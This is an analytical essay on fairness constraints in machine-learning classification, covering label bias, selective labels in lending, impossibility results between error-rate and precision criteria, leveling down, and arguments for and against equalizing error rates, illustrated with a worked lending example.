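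Two further results relax the requirement of an empty middle. The first compares the constrained classifier with the best classifier that may abstain on people with middling scores. If the abstaining classifier has equal true positive rates among the people it classifies, training on the biased data reproduces all its decisions about them. The second covers any class of models whose best model remains the best when the scores are slightly distorted, but it holds only for smaller amounts of bias. For example, if group B is 20% of the population, nobody is missing from the data, and the best model remains the best under distortions of 5%, the result holds when up to 25% of group B's qualified members are mislabeled.

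Sharma and Deshpande also study data that go through several rounds of bias, and derive a maximum number of rounds beyond which recovery is impossible. This limit can't be right in general, because several rounds have the same effect as one round with larger losses, and the original theorem allows losses of any size when group B is small. The number of rounds does matter when group B is large. If half the applicants came from group B and each round mislabeled half of its remaining positives, the employer would recover the best classifier after one round. After two rounds, rejecting everyone would be as accurate as the best classifier on the recorded labels, and after three it would be more accurate.

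### What a tolerance does to recovery

Both papers prove recovery only for exact equality. Sharma and Deshpande remark that their bias model leaves true positive rates unchanged, so a classifier that meets the tolerance on the biased data also meets it on the true data. They do not say which of these classifiers training would produce.

In the hiring example, any tolerance above zero makes the result worse. Rejecting a strong résumé from group B improves recorded accuracy, so the employer's classifier rejects as many as the tolerance allows:

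| Tolerance | Group B's true positive rate | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 77.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 77.1% | 79.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 77.3% | 79.3% |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| 0.80 | 0 | 79.0% | 74.0% |

A looser tolerance lowers true accuracy, but an employer that saw only the recorded labels would conclude that it raises accuracy. The damage from a small tolerance is modest, at 0.75 percentage points of true accuracy for each 0.10 of tolerance.

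With milder bias, the tolerance makes no difference. If the labels missed less than 37.5% of group B's qualified members, most strong résumés in the group would still be labeled positive, and ordinary training would find the best classifier without any constraint. It is still an open question how a tolerance affects recovery when scores vary continuously or when the bias depends on features.

### Experiments with two sets of labels

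To test recovery on real data, researchers need both the biased labels and the true ones. *ABCFair* (2024) uses SchoolPerformance, a dataset that has both. Among models trained on the biased labels, fairer models were less accurate when tested on biased labels but more accurate when tested on unbiased ones. The methods whose trade-offs looked best on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes earlier work with simulated fair labels that reached the same conclusion. These results agree with the theorem's main message, but they don't test its conditions.

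In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured the harm of uncorrected label bias. They changed positive labels to negative for a chosen share of the disadvantaged group in the training data, then tested the models on unaltered labels. Across seven datasets, including two of medical images, label bias made models more unfair than removing members of the group from the training data did. The models had no fairness constraint, so the experiment did not test whether equality of opportunity would solve the problem.

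Another approach is to model the labeling errors directly, as *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) did for celebrity photographs. Annotators had disagreed about features such as whether a mouth is slightly open. Modeling biases linked to several attributes improved predictions of the cleaned labels. However, removing the bias linked to one attribute did not make the model fair, because other features were correlated with group membership.

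### Outcomes seen only for accepted people

The recovery theorem allows qualified people to be missing at random. A bank's missing labels are far from random, because they belong to the people with low scores. *Hidden Tails* (2026) reports that LendingClub's records for 2012 contain 390,644 applications and only 53,367 loans, so repayment is unknown for 86% of applicants.

If the bank calculates true positive rates from its own loans, the measured gap is always zero. In the lending example, it sees 450 repayers in group A and 300 in group B, all of whom it accepted, so both measured rates are 1. The true rates are 0.90 and 0.60. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the measured gap is zero in general.

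Without further assumptions, the loan records barely constrain the gap. Anywhere from none to all of the refused applicants might have repaid, so group A's true positive rate could be between 0.64 and 1, and group B's between 0.29 and 1. The gap could be as large as 0.71 in group A's favor or 0.36 in group B's.

The bank could train a model on its past loans and use it to fill in the missing labels. Suppose the model correctly predicts 50 repayers among group A's refused applicants, but only 50 of the 200 in group B. Group B's measured rate is then 300/350, or 0.86, and the measured gap is 0.04. The bank would appear to meet a tolerance of 0.05 even though the true gap is 0.30.

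Valdrighi and colleagues show how accurate the model has to be. For each group, let x be the number of repayers the model wrongly adds, divided by all those it and the loan records label as repayers. If the model misses repayers, x is negative. The measured rate equals the true rate times 1 − x. The true gap is guaranteed to be within δ if the measured gap and the difference between the two groups' values of x are each at most δ/2. The limits are stricter if the model overestimates the number of repayers in either group. In the example, x is 0 for group A and −0.43 for group B, a difference far above the 0.025 that a tolerance of 0.05 allows.

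The bank cannot observe x, because it depends on the refused applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it by giving more weight to accepted applicants who resemble refused ones. This fails for refused applicants unlike anyone the bank has accepted, such as group B's applicants at 0.40. Their algorithm therefore makes the bank more likely to accept some people it would otherwise refuse. In partly simulated environments, it came close to the fairness and performance of an algorithm given every label.

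Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask what an auditor can learn about the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The auditor can estimate this trade-off if applicants with the same recorded features are equally likely to repay whether or not the bank accepted them, and if every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. Without these assumptions, the auditor can still sometimes prove that a classifier is inefficient and construct one that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are. That result measures fairness by demographic parity, which requires no labels, so it does not settle the question for equality of opportunity.

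Auditors face this problem even when they have unusually good access to data. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) obtained a US lending platform's full set of risk variables, but their main analysis covers only the 79,251 loans the platform funded in 2019. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, which suggests that Black borrowers received relatively favorable terms. This does not show whether, among applicants who would have repaid, the platform rejected Black applicants more often than others.

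Random assignment of decision makers can supply some of the missing outcomes. Courts in New York City assign bail cases to judges almost at random, and a lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict one would have detained. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used this variation to correct for the unseen outcomes of detained defendants. They define discrimination by comparing people who would behave the same way if released, much as equality of opportunity compares people with the same true label. Their algorithms eliminated discrimination in this sense and made more accurate predictions. A lender that uses one model for every decision has no such variation unless it approves some loans at random.

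## Effects on other error rates and on the people in each group

Suppose again that the bank in the lending example has correct labels for everyone. Tightening the tolerance changes the two true positive rates, how many defaulters the bank lends to, and its precision, which is the share of accepted people who are qualified. The table shows the most accurate classifier at three gaps, with group A's figure first in each pair.

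| Gap | Repayers accepted | Defaulters accepted | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 450, 300 | 150, 100 | 42.9%, 15.4% | 75%, 75% |
| 0.10 | 450, 400 | 150, 250 | 42.9%, 38.5% | 75%, 61.5% |
| 0 | 400, 400 | 133, 250 | 38.1%, 38.5% | 75%, 61.5% |

To narrow the gap to 0.10, the bank accepts 250 more people in group B. Of these, 100 repay and 150 default, which lowers the group's precision and more than doubles its false positive rate. To close the remaining 0.10, the bank refuses about 67 people in group A, 50 of whom would have repaid, and accepts no one else in group B.

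### An identity that links the rates

Precision and the two error rates cannot move independently. In a group of n people, a classifier accepts n × base rate × true positive rate qualified people, and n × (1 − base rate) × false positive rate unqualified ones. The second number divided by the first is the number of unqualified people accepted per qualified person, which equals (1 − precision)/precision. Rearranging gives

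false positive rate = [base rate/(1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × true positive rate.

Group A has 500 repayers and 350 defaulters, so its first factor is 1.43. Group B's is 0.77. With a precision of 75%, the second factor is one third in both groups. The unconstrained optimum therefore has a false positive rate of 1.43 × 1/3 × 0.90 = 0.43 in group A and 0.77 × 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.15 in group B.

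*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case with a larger difference in base rates, 50% and 30%. With a common threshold of 0.5, precision is similar in the two groups, at 73.1% and 68.5%, but the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 brings both of its error rates close to the first group's but, by the identity, reduces its precision to about 54%.

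### Why the criteria conflict

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, the identity implies that their false positive rates differ, unless the classifier accepts no qualified people or no unqualified ones.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Given those rates, the identity implies that if precision and true positive rates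 were equal, the false positive rate would be 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was higher because the score also gave a high-risk label to a larger share of Black reoffenders than white ones.

In that dispute the positive label is the bad outcome, so the false positive rate plays the role that the false negative rate plays in lending. A defendant who would not reoffend corresponds to a borrower who would repay. ProPublica was therefore alleging a failure of equality of opportunity when it complained that such defendants had unequal chances of a favorable decision.

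Chouldechova's result allows both equality of opportunity and equal precision, because equality of opportunity does not constrain the false positive rate. If the bank refuses 200 of group A's applicants at 0.75 and changes nothing in group B, both groups have a true positive rate of 0.60 and a precision of 75%. The false positive rate is 0.29 in group A and 0.15 in group B. But 150 of the refused applicants would have repaid, and no one in group B gains.

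Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.75, three quarters are qualified, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
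- Balance for the negative class: unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

They showed that a score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Smola and Smola (2026) give a short proof in *The Pokémon Theorem*. Let u be the average score of qualified people and v that of unqualified people, the same in both groups. A group's overall average score is then v + (u − v) × base rate, and calibration requires this to equal the base rate. If the groups have different base rates, the equation must hold at both. Since both sides are linear in the base rate, this is possible only if v = 0 and u = 1. Every qualified person then has a score of 1 and every unqualified person a score of 0, so prediction is perfect.

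The bank's score is calibrated, so it must fail at least one of the balance conditions, and it fails both. Repayers have an average score of 0.70 in group A and 0.57 in group B. The averages for defaulters are 0.44 and 0.33.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates, though equalizing error rates brings acceptance rates closer together. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, proved that under equalized odds the difference in acceptance rates equals the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. In the lending example, closing the gap happens to make the false positive rates nearly equal, so the formula nearly applies. It gives a difference in acceptance rates of 0.153 × 0.42, or about 0.06, compared with 0.36 before the bank did anything.

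*A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) measures each disparity by how much information one variable carries about another. Under exact equalized odds, the disparity in acceptance rates and the disparity in labels among people who receive the same decision add up to a fixed total, the information that group membership carries about the label. Reducing one therefore increases the other by the same amount.

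### Tolerances on several criteria at once

These results concern exact equality, but Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a score meets their three conditions approximately, the population must be close to one of the two exceptions. Smola and Smola give an explicit bound for calibrated scores. If neither class's average score differs between the groups by more than δ, then in each group the average shortfall from 1 among qualified people plus the average score of unqualified people is at most δ divided by the difference in base rates.

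At a tolerance of 0.05, the limit in the lending example is 0.05/0.153, or 0.33. The bank's score has a sum of 0.74 in group A and 0.76 in group B, so its error would have to fall by more than half to meet the limit. At a tolerance of 0.153, the limit is 1, which excludes nothing, not even a score that gives everyone their group's base rate.

A similar bound covers demographic parity and equalized odds together. The true positive rate minus the false positive rate can be at most

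(difference in acceptance rates + larger difference in error rates)/(difference in base rates).

With a tolerance of 0.05 on each, the ceiling is 0.65, well above the 0.47 that the unconstrained bank reaches in group A and the 0.45 it reaches in group B. The ceiling falls to 0.26 if each tolerance is 0.02, so the bank would have to distinguish repayers from defaulters much less well than it can.

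The lending example can be solved directly for precision. The table shows the most accurate classifier when the same tolerance applies to true positive rates, false positive rates and precision.

| Tolerance on all three | True positive rate, A and B | Precision, A and B | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | Undefined | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.45, 0.50 | 75%, 70% | 64.8% |
| 0.10 | 0.83, 0.73 | 75%, 65% | 72.2% |

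Under exact equality, the bank must refuse everyone. At a tolerance of 0.10, adding the other two criteria lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points compared with limiting the difference in true positive rates alone. At 0.05, adding them lowers accuracy by almost 7 points, and the bank refuses more than half of the applicants who would repay. For the same population, a change of a few hundredths in the tolerance can therefore determine whether the impossibility results severely restrict the bank or barely affect it.

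Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the results matter less in practice than researchers assume. Using a grid with steps of 0.01, they counted the combinations of error rates and precision that satisfy the identity in both groups. Across all pairs of base rates, the number rose from 3,640 under exact equality to 199,314 at a tolerance of 0.10. At a tolerance of 0.05, many combinations remained when the groups' base rates differed by less than 0.20.

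They also derived a formula for tolerances on the false positive rate, the false negative rate and overall accuracy. If both error rates match across groups, accuracy differs by the difference in base rates times the difference between the two error rates. If all three measures may differ between groups by up to γ, the false positive and false negative rates can be up to 2γ/Δ apart, where Δ is the difference in base rates. For γ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.20, this allows three quarters of all combinations of the two rates, though many of these are useless, such as a coin toss with both rates at 50%.

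The experiments used 32 combinations of outcome and protected attribute from five real datasets. The test for each combination was whether a set of k people, 30% of them unqualified, could meet limits on both error rates and precision. Some value of k worked in all but three cases. One of the three was a German exam in Ukraine, with base rates of 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students. Base rates differed slightly more between racial groups in New York for long commutes, but they were closer to one half, and selecting 5% to 55% of people worked.

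This evidence is limited because the search could use the true labels. It shows that a suitable set of people exists, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that would select it. They also found that small selections were easier to make fair, which they attribute to higher precision. It is probably also partly because a small selection reaches only a small share of qualified people, so the same tolerance allows a larger relative gap between groups. If 30% of people are qualified and a program selects 5% of everyone with 70% precision, it reaches about 12% of the qualified. A tolerance of 0.05 is then very loose, since rates of 0.14 and 0.09 would pass.

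*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) presents an algorithm that uses integer programming to adjust a trained model's decisions, keeping violations of demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision small at the same time. In experiments, it reduced all three violations with little loss of performance.

Changing the base rates can also avoid the conflict, without a tolerance. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, assume that people decide whether to become qualified partly in response to the classifier. Their mechanism first equalizes both error rates by randomizing some decisions. It then adjusts what a decision is worth in each group until the same share of both groups chooses to qualify. For example, the bank might offer group B cheaper loans. Once the shares are equal, the identity implies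 that precision is equal as well. However, the same decision may then have different consequences depending on a person's group.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampling hiring data to equalize base rates seemed to produce parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when measured against data from an audit study.

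Smola and Smola prove that for any finite list of criteria, two groups can satisfy all of them and still differ on some other measure, so meeting every criterion on a list does not establish that a classifier is fair. They acknowledge that whether the difference matters depends on the decision.

### Leveling down

In philosophy, "leveling down" means reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. The last step in the lending example is a clear case. The profit-maximizing bank closes the whole gap this way. Fan and colleagues' lender, which also had to cap its false positive rate, did nearly the same.

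How often this happens depends on how the scores are distributed. In the example, many people share the same score, so the bank finishes accepting people in group B before it refuses anyone in group A. When scores vary continuously in both groups, the two thresholds move together, and each tightening of the constraint admits some people in group B and refuses some in group A. Pure leveling down is then unlikely, but some leveling down normally accompanies the gains in group B.

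Equalized odds levels down more reliably. Smola and Smola compared the best classifier under exact equalized odds with the best threshold rule for each group separately, using three datasets of income and criminal justice records, each split at random ten times. The group whose outcomes were harder to predict lost nothing in any of the 30 cases, while the classifier had to perform worse on the other group to equalize the two.

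The bank could instead promise that no group's true positive rate will fall. It would then have to close the last 0.10 of the gap by lending to 250 group B applicants who each have a 0.20 chance of repaying. About 50 of them would repay and 200 would default, and group B's precision would drop to 50%. Leveling up avoids harm to group A, but it costs the bank considerably more and might harm the new borrowers.

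### A tolerance that leaves both groups worse off

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, ask whether a stricter tolerance at least helps the group it is meant to protect. They treat acceptance as a benefit and measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who are accepted, regardless of their labels. They also consider a third party, the learner (for instance, a bank), which wants a low training loss.

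Their classifier is a linear support vector machine, which separates the accepted from the refused by a straight boundary with a margin on either side. The constraint limits the covariance between group membership and a person's signed distance from the boundary. This is the kind of proxy that Lohaus and colleagues criticized. Because the constraint covers everyone, not just the qualified, it is closer to demographic parity than to equality of opportunity.

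The argument tracks a weight that training assigns to each person. The weight is zero for people safely beyond the margin on the correct side, at its maximum for those inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and usually in between for those exactly on the margin's edge. As the tolerance changes, the weights move in straight lines until someone switches category, and then they change direction. Hu and Chen draw two conclusions:

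1. Between switches, a tighter tolerance raises the learner's loss and changes nobody's decision. The learner is worse off and neither group is better off.
2. At a switch, one person's decision changes. If that person loses an acceptance, their group is worse off, the other group is unaffected and the learner's loss is higher.

The second conclusion holds if, as the tolerance tightens, the first person to switch is either someone with a negative label who leaves the maximum-weight category or someone with a positive label who enters it.

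In this proof, Hu and Chen wrongly treat everyone with the maximum weight as misclassified. That category also includes people inside the margin who are on the correct side of the boundary, so someone can enter or leave it without their decision changing. The argument can be repaired by tracking who crosses the boundary itself. If there are finitely many people and nobody is exactly on the boundary, a small enough tightening moves the boundary past no one, so the first conclusion still holds for small changes. The second conclusion holds whenever the first person to cross goes from accepted to rejected.

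The general theorem shows only that a decision maker who always prefers the stricter tolerance will sometimes violate the Pareto principle, which says not to choose an option that everyone affected likes less. On the Adult census data, the shares of men and women with positive predictions went up and down as the tolerance tightened.

The lending example is a stronger case, and it uses the true gap rather than a stand-in. If the bank may not use group membership, the most accurate way to close the last 0.10 of the gap is to refuse a third of the applicants at 0.75. The bank then accepts 300 repayers in each group, down from 450 in group A and 400 in group B, and its decisions are less accurate. The bank and the applicants in both groups would therefore prefer a tolerance of 0.10.

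This cannot happen to group B if the bank uses the most accurate group thresholds, because group B's threshold then only falls as the tolerance tightens, and no member who was accepted becomes rejected. The worst outcome is the one-sided loss in group A. Rules against using group membership in decisions are therefore partly responsible for the harm that Hu and Chen describe.

### Borrowers who default

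Counting every acceptance as a benefit is questionable for loans, because a borrower who defaults may lose savings and will find it harder to borrow again. Of the 250 loans that narrow the gap to 0.10, 150 end in default.

Suppose a repaid loan benefits the borrower by one unit and a default harms them by h units. A loan to someone with a score of 0.40 has an average benefit of 0.40 − 0.60h, which is positive only if h is below two thirds. If h is 2, group B's total benefit falls from 300 − 200 = 100 units to 400 − 500 = −100. Group B would then be better off with no loans at all, even though its true positive rate has risen to 0.80.

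With the same h, group A's applicants at 0.75 still gain a quarter of a unit on average from a loan. Refusing them loans to close the last 0.10 of the gap therefore also does harm, so every step towards equality leaves the affected borrowers worse off on average.

The calculation treats all defaults alike and ignores what applicants know about themselves. Some of the 250 may have good reasons, which the bank cannot see, to think they will repay. The effects also extend beyond a single loan. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Liu, Mouzannar and their respective co-authors in which many common fairness constraints could help or harm a group in the long run, depending on how decisions change its members. In other settings h may be close to zero. For example, an unqualified person loses little when a program offers them free tutoring.

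### The case against equal error rates

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that designers should not try to equalize error rates. Error rates normally differ when the groups' risks differ, a problem known as infra-marginality. Equalizing the error rates requires treating some low-risk people as high-risk, or the reverse.

In the lending example, with a gap of zero, the bank refuses some people in group A who have a 75% chance of repaying and accepts everyone in group B with a 40% chance. A refused applicant from group A could fairly object that the bank accepted people about half as likely to repay.

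Corbett-Davies and Goel propose instead to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using the protected attribute if it helps, and then apply one threshold to everyone. This maximizes total welfare if the costs and benefits of a decision are the same for everyone. They give an example from criminal justice, where women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk.

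They acknowledge that accurate estimates need accurate labels, and that arrests for minor drug offenses do not measure drug use equally well in every group. They also accept that separate thresholds can be justified when decisions have wider effects, for example if lending on different terms would improve the long-run distribution of wealth. But they doubt that equalizing error rates is a good way to pursue such aims.

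### Replies

One reply starts from the critics' own admission that a calibrated score and a single threshold do not prevent deliberate discrimination. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's example, a bank ignores applicants' incomes and credit histories and scores them by neighborhood alone. Suppose the bank in the lending example discards everything it knows about group B's applicants except their group. It then gives them all a score of 0.43, which is calibrated, and refuses them all. The gap in true positive rates rises to 0.90.

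This supports using the gap as a diagnostic, as Hardt and colleagues proposed, but it does not show that the bank should be required to close the gap by changing thresholds. The remedy here is for the bank to use the information it threw away, which the critics would also recommend. The disagreement is sharper when the information does not exist yet and the bank would have to pay for it. Hardt and colleagues would make the bank bear the cost of lacking that information until it pays to get it.

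Error rates also have a practical advantage for a regulator, according to Jung and colleagues. To test whether a lender uses the same threshold for every group, the regulator has to compare the applicants in each group who only just got a loan, and it may be unable to identify them if the lender saw information that the regulator did not. The regulator can compare error rates without identifying these applicants, although it needs the outcomes of refused applicants, which are often missing.

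Jung and colleagues' main argument concerns incentives for the people being judged. In their model, people decide whether to commit a crime, and a court then sees evidence of what they did. A guilty verdict costs a person κ. Committing the crime raises the expected punishment by

κ × (share of offenders convicted − share of innocent people convicted).

The court minimizes crime by making this difference as large as possible. If the evidence is equally informative in both groups, the same standard of evidence maximizes the difference in both, and the error rates are equal. A court that uses each group's crime rate to judge individuals guesses more accurately but deters less crime, because nobody can change their group's crime rate by staying innocent.

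This argument is a serious answer to the claim that a single threshold on risk is best for society, but it assumes that people respond to the rule and that the evidence is equally informative across groups. If the evidence is more informative for some groups than others, the best rule depends on how it differs, and equalizing error rates may or may not come close to that rule. The argument also supports equalizing both error rates, which is more than equality of opportunity requires.

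The lending example fails the second assumption. If applicants could choose whether to become people who repay, doing so would raise their chance of a loan by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Under the unconstrained optimum, that difference is 0.47 in group A and 0.45 in group B. Closing the gap in true positive rates lowers it to 0.42 in both groups, so the constraint slightly weakens the incentive for everyone.

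### The tolerance each view supports

Applied to the lending example, these views lead to very different tolerances.

| View | Tolerance |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone, or equal precision without new refusals | 0.30 or more, so that the constraint never binds |
| The gap as a diagnostic | No limit on decisions, but a level that triggers an investigation |
| Borrowers' welfare | 0.30 if a default does more than two thirds as much harm as a repaid loan does good; otherwise 0.10 |
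| No leveling down | 0.10, where further tightening only takes loans away |
| Making the bank pay for poor predictions | 0.10, for the reason below |
| Jung and colleagues' incentives | Zero for both error rates if evidence is equally informative; otherwise no general answer |

In this example, the argument about poor predictions supports tightening the tolerance to 0.10 but no further. Without a constraint, buying data that reveals which of group B's 250 applicants at 0.40 will repay raises the bank's accuracy by 5 percentage points. The gain is 6.25 points at a tolerance of 0.20 and 7.5 points at 0.10. It stops growing below 0.10 because the bank is then refusing people in group A, and it would have to refuse just as many with the new data. A stricter tolerance would deny those applicants loans without giving the bank any more reason to buy the data.

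Hu and Chen suggest that a classifier can also be judged by how much weight it implicitly gives to each person's welfare. Errors can be weighed in the same way. As the bank narrows the gap from 0.30 to 0.10, it acts as if refusing a repayer in group B were three times as bad as refusing one in group A. Below 0.10, the ratio is five to one. Someone who thinks that past exclusion justifies the first ratio but not the second should stop at 0.10.
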